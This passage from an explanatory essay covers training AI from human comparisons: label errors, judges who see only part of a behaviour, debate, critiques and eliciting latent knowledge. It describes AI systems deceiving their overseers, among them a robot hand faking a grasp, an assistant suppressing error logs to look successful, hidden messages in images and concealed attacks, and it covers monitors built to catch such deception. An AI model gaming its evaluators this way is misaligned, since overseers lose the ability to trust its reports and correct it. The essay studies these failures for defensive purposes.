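This arithmetic is the strongest argument for spending long evaluations on few cases. But a signal that occasionally jumps to −79 makes training very unstable unless the reward model is already good enough to keep the corrections small. Unlabelled data can in principle improve the reward model by teaching it to recognise what is in a scene before anyone labels it. Ibarz and colleagues tried a leading technique of this kind on Atari games, but it hardly reduced the number of labels they needed and made training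 less stable.

### Early experiments with wrong labels

Christiano and colleagues made an early attempt to cope with mistakes by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. When fitting the reward model, they replace the Bradley-Terry probability $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. Suppose the reward model gives A a probability of 99.99% and the judge picks B. Under the plain formula, this label pushes the scores in proportion to 0.9999, almost as hard as any label can. With the allowance for random answers, the push is below 0.002, so training in effect treats the label as a mistake.

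This allowance is sensible if the wrong label is a slip. But 95 out of 100 judges might prefer a fluent proof with a mistake in it, while the other five notice the mistake. The allowance predicts exactly this split when the fluent proof is overwhelmingly better and judges sometimes answer at random, so the five correct labels count as errors.

Ibarz and colleagues kept the allowance and measured the effect of label errors. They trained systems on nine Atari games, starting from recordings of an expert player and then adding as many as 6,800 comparisons. Their human contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Similar error rates in a simulated judge had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and hard to reach.

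Random mistakes only partly explain why human labels did worse than simulated ones. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the reward model sometimes rewarded dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise dying, and the system became passive. They also tended to favour clips in which it seemed to be exploring in particular directions, perhaps to encourage exploration, but it got stuck repeating fruitless movements. Extra human labels improved the results in Pong, so effort helped there. But the contractors consistently preferred things other than the score, and averaging their labels does not remove such preferences.

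Lee and colleagues found random errors more harmful. They tested two training methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with six kinds of simulated judge. One judge was always right, one was wrong 10% of the time, and one chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes erred. The others skipped pairs in which neither clip was good, declared ties, or gave more weight to the end of a clip. Both methods worked fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with either of the judges that made errors. Softening the labels, so that the reward model was never trained towards complete certainty, did not help.

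These results are hard to reconcile with those from Atari, because the tasks, the algorithms and the number of labels all differed. Both sets of experiments also used networks that are small by current standards. Wu's finding that a language reward model stayed better than chance until half its labels were wrong fits the more optimistic results. But a reward model that is merely better than chance may still train a poor policy, so the two kinds of findings do not conflict.

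### The efficiency results of 2026

The strongest recent evidence for the view is *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a nine-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma on up to 200,000 prompts. For the baseline, they collected all the comparisons on answers from the original model, then fitted a reward model and trained the language model. Their new method updated both models after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current language model wrote 16 answers. Each of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer in every possible pair the judge would prefer, and the judge saw the pair on which their predictions varied most.

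In one of the examples, the task is to decide whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the judge had to choose between two different classifications.

The new method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the baseline trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues attribute the gain to the choice of pairs, the constant updating and a small change to the training signal that stops performance from collapsing partway through. They also expect that a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with the baseline, but this is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each method's results and extended the baseline's curve to 5,000 times as many comparisons as they had prompts. In choosing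 the type of curve, they assumed that performance keeps improving until the trained model beats the original every time.

The judge in these experiments was a simulator, a reward model built on a larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers in each pair and chose one at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Its errors were therefore independent and unbiased, and they followed the same formula that the new method used to interpret them. The simulator also graded the final policies. The study is good evidence that developers can use far fewer labels if the judge errs in this way, but it could not test whether people do. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as AI answers grow more complex, and they suggest having AI systems help.

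Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study the case Shlegeris describes, where an expert can judge the work but not nearly enough of it for training. They had Qwen3-8B write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for AI safety experiments. The expert was a stronger Claude model, which assessed each piece in detail and gave it a score instead of comparing it with another. The weaker model that did the writing also learned to grade like the expert and stood in for it during training. The researchers periodically collected new expert assessments to update the stand-in.

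They first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. They then measured how much of that improvement the cheaper methods achieved:

| Source of the training signal | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model grading without the expert's help | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker model with a grading guide drawn from the expert's assessments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
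| Weaker model trained on the expert's assessments | about 80% with 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

The written reasons mattered more than the scores. A stand-in that learned from the scores alone soon became useless. Within 200 training steps of every update, the policy was getting better by the stand-in's standard but worse by the expert's. A stand-in that learned from the written comments alone did as well as one that had both. This suggests that a judge who has spent an hour on a comparison should explain his choice as well as record it.

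Ye and Benton tried having the expert assess the pieces on which the stand-in's grades varied most, or those on which the stand-in disagreed most with the expert, but neither method beat picking at random. Pair selection was central to the DeepMind result, so the benefit of selection seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. More importantly, they defined success by the expert's verdict. The expert's scores for the same story varied by four or five points out of 100, which is random error, but the study had no outside standard for detecting consistent error. Both 2026 studies therefore show how easily a system can learn a given judge's standard, but not whether that standard is right.

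### Where the argument needs unbiased errors

The derivation of the label count uses the bound $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$, which depends on two assumptions. The first is that the labels are independent, so that each label multiplies the bound by another factor, which is why the number of labels $n$ appears in the exponent. The second is that the edge $\varepsilon$ is positive for the pair in question, not just on average over all pairs.

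Suppose judges are right 60% of the time overall. On four fifths of the pairs, they are right 70% of the time. The other pairs contain something misleading, such as a confident tone, and judges are right on only 20% of them. With enough labels per pair, the majority will be right on nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. Accuracy therefore rises from 60% to about 80%, and adding more labels does not raise it further.

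The same limit appears in the variance, which measures how widely the share of correct labels scatters around its average. If $q$ is the judges' overall accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between two labels on the same pair, the variance for $n$ labels is

$$q(1-q)\left[\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right]$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks as $n$ grows, but the second does not. In the example $\rho$ is one sixth, so the variance never falls below that of six independent labels, however many the developers buy for a pair. Hiring different judges helps only if different things mislead them. Contractors with the same instructions, training and time pressure may well make the same mistakes.

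Somebody who holds the effort view can reasonably reply that labels that are right 45% of the time contain as much information as labels that are right 55% of the time, for anyone who knows to reverse them. Developers can find out whether to reverse them by giving a random sample of pairs a long, careful evaluation and checking the quick labels against it. By the same calculation as before, about 270 careful verdicts are enough to tell a 45% judge from a 55% one with a 5% risk of error. Developers would need to think of each kind of pair on which the quick labels might go wrong, and repeat the check for each.

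The reply strengthens the view considerably, because it means that more data and effort can correct many systematic errors. But it depends on the careful verdict being right, so it fails for hidden differences, which a judge can't detect however closely they look. The checks could also go out of date if training moves the policy towards behaviour that misleads the judge.

### When the program misreads the choice

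Training can also go wrong when the judge makes no mistakes, if the program has a wrong model of how he chooses. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used assumes that he compares the total reward earned within each clip. People may instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were, given where the robot started and ended up.

In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed modelling this with regret, a measure of how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V$ be the most that the robot could still earn from a given position. In a simple world without chance events, the regret of a clip is

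$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward in the clip} + V(\text{end})\right]$$

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step and has to reach a door ten steps to the east. In one clip it takes three steps east, and in another it takes three steps west. Any sensible judge prefers the first clip, but both earn −3, so under the total-reward formula a judge should be indifferent. The first clip leaves the robot seven steps from the door, where it can still finish with −10, the best possible total, so the clip's regret is 0. The second leaves it 13 steps away, where it can finish with −16 at best, so that clip's regret is 6.

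A program that assumes the judge adds up rewards cannot explain this choice by a penalty of one point per step. It must instead assign a higher reward to steps east than to steps west. As long as the door stays where it is, the mistake is harmless and may even speed up learning, since the robot is rewarded for progress. If somebody moves the door to the west side of the room, the reward model will send the robot the wrong way. More comparisons from the first room would only have strengthened the evidence for rewarding steps east.

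This may partly explain why the contractors' credit for apparent progress helped performance in Enduro but hurt it in Montezuma's Revenge. In both games, the program used this credit as information about reward.

Lee and colleagues warn that training can lead to poor conclusions about what people want if it does not model how they depart from the formula. Modelling a departure correctly requires knowing what it is, and several explanations may fit the same choices. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's choices between clips better than total reward did, and that the policies it produced were closer to what people wanted. They also proved that if judges choose by regret, a program built on that assumption can recover an equivalent reward function from unlimited comparisons. The total-reward model has no such guarantee, and in several settings even unlimited choices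 that fit it perfectly do not determine the reward.

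## The view that some differences cannot be seen, however much data there is

Judging more carefully helps only if a careful judge can see a difference that a hasty one missed. A case from the 2017 work on simulated robots shows that this is not always possible. The researchers wanted a robot hand to grasp an object, and judges compared videos of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI reports that the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for judges to estimate depth. Watching the original videos for longer would probably not have helped much, because they gave little sense of how far the hand was from the object.

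The other case is the penalty for large torques, which Christiano and colleagues removed because judges could not see torque. They reasoned that a formula that included torque was a poor guide to what people prefer when they watch a robot. They could instead have made torque visible, for example by colouring each joint according to the force on it. Removing the penalty changed the task, which was reasonable in an experiment on learning people's preferences but would be unsuitable for a real robot whose motors wear out under strain.

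Neither remedy involved collecting more labels. The robot hand is the more worrying case because rewarding it for the judges' approval trained it to fake a grasp, whereas comparisons that leave out torque only fail to discourage the robot from using too much force.

### Why more labels do not help

Let $o(A)$ stand for everything the judge sees of behaviour A. Apart from his own moods and slips, his choice between A and B can depend only on $o(A)$ and $o(B)$. Now take two behaviours, A and A′, that differ in true quality but look the same to him, so that $o(A) = o(A')$. For any third behaviour B,

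$$P(A \succ B) = P(A' \succ B)$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula, each of these probabilities fixes the gap between two scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = \ln\frac{P(A' \succ B)}{1 - P(A' \succ B)} = r_{A'} - r_B$$

A reward model that fits the judge's choices must therefore give A and A′ the same score, $r_A = r_{A'}$, however many labels it is trained on. Comparing A with A′ directly doesn't help either, because the judge can only guess between them.

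The reward model may have more information than the judge. In the 2017 experiments, it received the robot's observations and actions, while the judge saw a video. It might therefore have been able to distinguish high torque from low torque, but the labels did not train it to score them differently. If it happened to do so anyway, no label would have corrected it.

Judges can still discourage a hidden property indirectly, through its visible effects. Large torques may make a robot jerk, and if judges dislike jerky movement, the policy will tend to use less torque. This stops working if the policy learns to use large torques without jerking.

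The derivation applies only if the two behaviours look exactly alike. If a difference is faintly visible, so that judges are right 50.1% of the time, enough labels will reveal it. The cautious formula then gives about 1.5 million labels for a 5% chance of a wrong majority.

### A failure with the evidence covered up

Suppose an AI assistant has to install a program, and the judge reads a log that records only errors. The assistant can install the program properly, fail and leave the error message in the log, or fail and suppress the message. The third outcome is the worst, because the user has a broken program and doesn't know it.

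From experience, the judge thinks 90% of empty logs come from proper installations. He therefore values an empty log at $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7$.

| Behaviour | True quality | What the log shows | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper installation | 2 | nothing | 1.7 |
| Failure, message left in | 0 | an error | 0 |
| Failure, message suppressed | −1 | nothing | 1.7 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the human evaluator prefers the covered-up failure to the open one 85% of the time. He is equally likely to prefer the covered-up failure or the proper installation.

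Suppose the assistant installs a program properly in 30% of its attempts. If it leaves error messages alone, its average true quality is 0.6 and its average score is 0.51. If it suppresses them, its true quality falls to −0.1 and its score rises to 1.7. Training on these scores teaches it to suppress the messages. It then has no incentive to get better at installing programs, because its failures score as high as its successes.

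A more suspicious judge does not solve the problem, because he still gives the same value to both behaviours that produce an empty log. If he thinks only 20% of empty logs are genuine, he values an empty log at −0.4, so an open failure scores higher than a covered-up one. But it also scores higher than a proper installation, so the assistant does best by failing openly every time.

### A judge who knows less than the system

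In 2016, Paul Christiano gave a condition for avoiding this. If a judge is to evaluate a system's behaviour directly, he has to be better informed than the system about what is good. Write $U$ for true quality, $J$ for what the judge knows and $S$ for what the system knows. The judge's score is his best estimate, $E[U \mid J]$. If $J$ includes everything in $S$, a standard rule of probability gives

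$$E\big[\,E[U \mid J]\,\big|\,S\,\big] = E[U \mid S]$$

The left-hand side is the score the system can expect, and the right-hand side is the true quality it can expect. When the two sides are equal, a system that aims for the highest score will choose the same behaviour as one that aims for the highest quality. The condition fails in the installation example because the assistant has information about the failure that the judge lacks. The assistant can expect a score of 1.7 for a behaviour worth −1.

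Christiano gives an example in which even a much smarter judge could struggle to meet the condition. A system has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with some changes. The system has to look at only one picture to do this, but the judge can't rule out copying without considering every picture the system might have copied. The system has an advantage in judging this picture because it has access to the process that produced it.

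Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives further examples. In one, a system writes down part of a solution to a sudoku puzzle, and the judge has to say whether those numbers belong to any complete solution. He can solve the puzzle himself, but will probably find a different solution. This example only works for puzzles too big for a computer to search. In another, the judge wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages, but a well-hidden message looks like ordinary variation in the pixels. He has to give all the pictures the same score, so the system gains nothing by leaving messages out.

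The sudoku case is easier to fix because the system can prove its answer by showing the rest of the solution, and developers can reward it for doing so. Someone can prove that a picture contains a message, but there is no similarly short proof that it contains none. The judge therefore needs a way to bring out evidence against a behaviour, which is one purpose of critiques and debate.

Replacing comparison with imitation doesn't avoid the problem. Developers can train a second network to distinguish an imitator's pictures from a person's, and reward the imitator when that network classifies its pictures as the person's. But the second network may be no better than the judge at recognising a copy. Developers can't give it access to the imitator's internal workings either, because that would reveal which pictures the imitator made.

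Showing the judge how the system produced the picture is more promising. If the system looked up a painting while drawing, the developers can tell the judge which one. This is much harder if the system memorised the painting during training, because the information is spread across the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Arbital adds that the judge would have to understand something about how the system works internally.

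Developers could also train the system to explain its behaviour, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and the pictures it learned from. But a system rewarded for the judge's approval has a reason to leave out anything that would lower its score. If developers instead reward it for being informative, it may choose behaviour that is easy to explain over behaviour that is good.

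### What training rewards when the judge sees only part

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem mathematically. In its model, the system sees everything, while the judge sees only part of it and assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced what he sees. He then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the quality he expects given those probabilities. Lang and colleagues call this model of the judge optimistic, because real judges are less rational, and they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

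Let $G$ be the true quality of a course of events and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the quality the judge expects from what he sees. In the installation example, these are the second and last columns of the table. Their averages over everything a policy does are its true performance, $J$, and its apparent performance, $J_{\text{obs}}$. If a given course of events looks the same to the judge every time it occurs, standard training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

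The judge's mistakes can go in either direction. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$, or zero. With a bar for a policy's average, Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar{E}^+$ is higher and so is $J_{\text{obs}}$. The policy looks better partly because the judge overestimates it more.
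- **Overjustification:** $\bar{E}^-$ is lower and so is $J$. The policy corrects the judge's low opinion of it, but does worse work as a result.

Overjustification is less intuitive, since informing the judge is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning what to do next with the adviser. If the student spends the whole hour on the report, the adviser learns more about last week, but they have no time left to plan.

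Their main theorem is that if a truly best policy doesn't look best, and a policy that looks best isn't truly best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that for any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so both sides of the equation are larger for it, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower $J$ is overjustification. "Deceptive" here does not imply an intention to deceive. The assistant that suppresses its error messages shows deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.89, compared with zero for the one that leaves them in. The theorem also holds for direct preference optimisation,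 because it learns from the same choices.

Lang and colleagues also simulated two installation tasks. In one, the assistant can hide the errors from a failed installation of CUDA, a software package for graphics cards. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge has to guess whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure. If he thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the assistant learns to hide errors. In the other task, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can print a long log that the judge would rather not read. If he is too suspicious of a missing message, the assistant learns to print the log.

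A judge who knew exactly how the policy behaves would avoid both problems. In the earlier example, he would know that only 30% of the suppressing assistant's empty logs are genuine, so he would value them at −0.1, the true average. He would value the honest assistant's empty logs at 2. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, and such a judge would hardly need to look at the logs.

The more practical remedy is to add a checker that sees more than the judge does. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that carry out tasks in many steps. The ordinary reward depends on a partial view, mainly the final result. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record and either describes a deception or reports that there is none. A verifier then checks the monitor's claim against the record.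 The monitor scores $c$ for exposing a real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and $-c$ for a false accusation or a missed deception. The system being trained loses points in proportion to the monitor's score.

Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalty outweighs the gain from deceiving, the system is honest at every equilibrium of this game. A verifier that makes mistakes can also be good enough, because a correct report is worth at least $c$ more than an incorrect one. If each score is off by less than $c/2$, the monitor still does best by being accurate, though the penalty must also remain large enough. In tests with small language models on role-playing, search and shopping tasks, the method reduced deception in role-playing 26% better than the strongest alternative.

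This would catch the assistant that suppresses its error messages, because the command to suppress them is in the record, but it would catch a system that copies a painting from memory only if something in the record shows the copying. The guarantee also depends on a verifier that can recognise deception once the monitor has pointed to it.

### Working back from what the judge believed

If developers can't show the judge more, they might still be able to interpret his choices better. A judge who prefers the clip with the fake grasp believes that the hand is holding the object. If the program accounted for this belief, it could treat his choice as evidence that he likes grasping and reward real grasps.

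Lang and colleagues investigate how much a program could learn from unlimited comparisons if it knew the judge's beliefs exactly. They find that it can sometimes recover the true quality of every course of events, up to an added constant, but that in other cases some ambiguity always remains.

The installation example shows why. The program knows that the judge values an empty log at 1.7 and believes there is a 90% chance of a proper installation. Let $x$ be the value he puts on a proper installation and $y$ the value he puts on a covered-up failure. Then

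$$0.9x + 0.1y = 1.7$$

The true values, $x = 2$ and $y = -1$, solve this equation. So do $x = 1$ and $y = 8$, which would make covering up failures the best thing the assistant could do. More comparisons of the same logs only make the figure of 1.7 more precise.

Suppose the assistant sometimes prints a detailed log that proves the installation worked, and the judge doesn't mind reading it. He values this log at 2, so $x = 2$, and the equation gives $y = -1$. The program can infer that he dislikes covered-up failures, although he has never knowingly seen one.

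Lang and colleagues ran four experiments on their two tasks, all with a simulated judge. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three of the experiments, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

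But nobody can write down a judge's probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. In their model, each feature has a value, and the quality of a behaviour is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The judge's feedback applies the same values to the features he believes are present. A program given both the real and the believed features can work out the quality of every behaviour if each real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations the judge has believed he was seeing. In the installation example, the detailed log supplied the missing combination.

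The model covers judges who see everything but can't interpret it, such as someone who reads every line of a mathematical proof and still wrongly believes that it has the feature "correct". Lang and Forré also show that the program's features don't have to match the judge's exactly, provided the program can represent any values and feedback that the judge's features allow. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the proposal is preliminary and untested.

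Li and colleagues object that methods of this kind require someone to specify the judge's possible beliefs manually, which doesn't work for tasks carried out in free-form language. Lang and Forré's proposal is meant to remove that requirement. But the program must also detect whether the hand grasped the ball, and a developer whose program could do this reliably might simply tell the judge the result.

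### Asking the system what it knows

The information that the judge lacks is often somewhere in the system. The problem of getting it out is called eliciting latent knowledge, after a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera in the vault will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their verdicts, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video the model rates highest.

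Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and then put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, so people would approve the plan. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the trick in some way. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

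The natural approach is to train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening. Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answers and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. But two different reporters would do equally well on the simple cases. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases. If people make mistakes in the simple cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

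Christiano and colleagues then consider ways to get better labels. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the results, since he knows what he did. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands.

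AI assistants could teach people the physics, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor. Training can produce a network that predicts accurately without producing an explanation a person could follow. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but it might not contain anything they recognise as a diamond.

These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues want a method that keeps working however capable AI systems become, so they reject any method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore do not show that an ordinary reporter trained on simple cases would be dishonest. It might well learn to be a direct translator, which they find plausible at first sight. In 2021 they expected significant progress within a year, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved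 in 2024. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which looks for signs that the predictor reached its forecast of a safe diamond in an unusual way.

Even an honest reporter would not reveal everything that could mislead a judge. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it can produce a behaviour that happens to exploit a flaw in their judgement even if nothing in the system represents that flaw, in which case the reporter would have no knowledge of it to report.

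### Refusing what the judge does not understand

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, suggested to Christiano in an online discussion that a judge who can't tell whether a behaviour is good could mark it down. Dai accepted that this would limit the system to what the judge can understand, but thought that was fine if developers could later improve the judge's abilities.

Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. A judge who rejects these actions loses their benefits, and a developer who rejects them ends up with a weaker system than a competitor who doesn't. Improving the judge may not help for long, because by the time he understands one such action, the system may be capable of others he doesn't understand.

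Dai asked why the judge couldn't approve an action after seeing that it has good results, without knowing why it works. Christiano answered that good results can be faked. Suppose he wants an AI system to protect his computer from attack and rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. He could see all the data passing through the machine and still not recognise an attack in it. A system trained this way might learn to hide attacks instead of stopping them.

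Dai wondered whether the judge's real disadvantage was memory, since the system has absorbed lessons from all its training data while the judge looks at each case afresh. He suggested that perhaps the judge should have access to the data too. Christiano agreed that the judge could study the data, but saw no guarantee that the judge would find every pattern that training had built into the system.

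He also doubted that "accept only what you understand" is a clear rule. The judge understands some consequences of any action but not others, so he can't neatly divide actions into those he understands and those he doesn't. Dai suggested that the judge ask himself how much he would approve of an action if he had thought of it himself. The judge might overlook some harm, but he runs that risk with his own decisions. Christiano thought the cases were different because someone who works out a sophisticated plan usually understands why it works, whereas a system that searches through many plans for one the judge will approve of may find one he approves of only because he has overlooked something.

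Dai pointed out that people also take this risk when they repeat whatever seems to have worked. Someone with a faulty attack detector might try various defences, find one that silences the detector, and keep using it. Christiano had already conceded much of this. He thought that judges need to learn from past results, and that doing so brings the danger back even if they approve only actions they expect to turn out well.

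Refusal is therefore a real safeguard, but it has serious drawbacks. The suspicious judge in the installation example marked down proper installations along with the covered-up failures. Refusal also gives up part of the original attraction of comparison, that people can recognise good behaviour they could not have produced. And while a judge who understands only one of two behaviours can prefer that one, a judge who understands neither and marks both down has no preference to record.

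## The view that a judge can be helped to tell

A judge who doesn't understand a behaviour can ask for help instead of marking it down. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues propose that AI systems trained on simpler tasks should help people judge systems that do harder ones. On this view, the comparison assumption has to hold for people together with the AI systems helping them, not necessarily for people alone. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they hope the methods will keep working as AI systems improve.

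Help changes what the judge must be able to tell, but he must still be able to tell something for himself. Suppose two AI systems have each written a payroll program of 10,000 lines. Program A is neat and program B is clumsy, but A pays employees twice if they change departments mid-month. The judge has one day to compare programs that would take him weeks to read, and on his own he would choose A. The bug is in the text in front of him, so the difference isn't hidden, but he is unlikely to find it in time.

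### Critiques

The simplest help is a critic, another AI system that looks for flaws in each program. It reports that A makes a full payslip for every department an employee worked in that month, and gives the line number. The judge invents an employee who moves from sales to accounts on the 15th, runs A and gets two payslips. The check takes him ten minutes, and he now prefers B.

He didn't have to find the bug, but he did have to tell that it was real and mattered more than B's clumsiness. Training the critic takes the same ability. Developers can have the critic write two reports on one program and ask the judge which is more useful. A judge who can't tell real bugs from invented ones will teach the critic to invent convincing ones.

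A critic's result is harder to interpret when it finds nothing. Say half of such programs have a serious bug. If the critic finds 80% of these bugs, a program it passes still has a one in six chance of containing one. If it finds only 20%, the chance is 44%, and the judge has learned very little. He therefore needs to know what share of bugs the critic finds, and he can't work that out from the fact that it found none in this program.

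*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early experiments. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques from a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues reported similar help with AI-written code in 2024. The critics sometimes made up problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so critics may not keep up with the systems they examine.

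### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Training rewards whichever system convinces him, at the other's expense. A debate about program A might go like this:

1. The attacker claims that employees who change department get paid twice, and cites the function that makes the payslips.
2. The defender replies that a later function deletes duplicate payslips.
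3. The attacker replies that this function only deletes payslips with the same department code, so it leaves both.
4. The judge reads the line that compares payslips and checks whether it includes the department code.

With a critique alone, the judge would have only the attacker's first claim. If he couldn't run the program, a false claim about B might look just as good. In a debate, the opponent can refute a false claim. If every exchange halves the code in dispute, 14 exchanges are enough to get from 10,000 lines to one. The judge must still tell which of two contradictory claims about that line is correct.

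Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, set out the reasoning formally. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ an answer, and $v$ the judge's verdict after reading the arguments. One side makes arguments $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the answer, and the other makes replies $r_1$ and $r_2$. The judge is suitable if, for each question, the following holds for the correct answer and no other:

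$$\exists p_1\, \forall r_1\, \exists p_2\, \forall r_2:\quad v(x, p_1, r_1, p_2, r_2) = y$$

In words, there is an opening argument such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a second argument that wins whatever the opponent says next. A perfect debater can then always win with the correct answer, and a perfect opponent can always defeat a wrong one. With enough rounds, a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle questions far beyond his own ability to answer. (Technically, these are the problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.)

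This guarantee requires more of the judge than the comparison assumption does, because he must be right every time the debate comes down to something he can check, not just slightly more often than chance. It also requires debaters to find the mistakes in each other's arguments, which a dishonest debater might prevent by making its argument too long and tangled to follow. Researchers have designed more complicated forms of debate to deal with this.

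### Splitting the judgement

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described another approach, iterated amplification, in 2018. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current AI system answer them, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new system to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the new system answer the easier questions in the next round. For program A, the judge might ask whether each of 500 pieces of code does what its description says.

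Recursive reward modelling, the method that Leike and colleagues propose, uses the same idea but trains each system on the judge's feedback. For payroll programs, it could work as follows:

1. The judge compares short tests for single functions, and developers train an assistant to write the kind he prefers.
2. Using those tests, he compares reports on how the parts of a program fit together, and developers train an assistant to write such reports.
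3. Using those reports, he compares whole programs, and developers train a system to write programs.

The judge works without help only when he compares short tests. After that, he must be able to tell which report or program is better given what his assistants tell him, and he relies on them for more and more of the detail. Leike and colleagues point out that each assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps him judge.

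The judge must also ask the right smaller questions. In program A, one function makes a payslip for each department, and another deletes payslips with the same department code. Both do exactly what their descriptions say, so the judge can answer "yes" to all 500 questions and still miss the bug. He finds it only if he also asks whether one employee can receive two payslips. Leike and colleagues warn that a system may do anything in an area the evaluation leaves out. They suggest having one assistant propose how to split the evaluation and another look for omissions.

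They also leave open whether errors accumulate. If each of 500 checks wrongly reports a fault 1% of the time, a program with no faults gets five false alarms on average and has less than a 1% chance of getting none. Checking every alarm a second time would reduce the average to 0.05, provided the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. A debate largely avoids this problem because the judge looks only at the part in dispute.

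### When help produces better labels

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives a weak judge more accurate labels. A stronger model answered each problem and argued for its answer. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and argued its case. A weaker model then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In the baseline, called consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, all with solutions a program could check.

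The researchers scored the judges separately on correct and incorrect answers and averaged the two scores, so a judge who approved everything would do badly even if most answers were right.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
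| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
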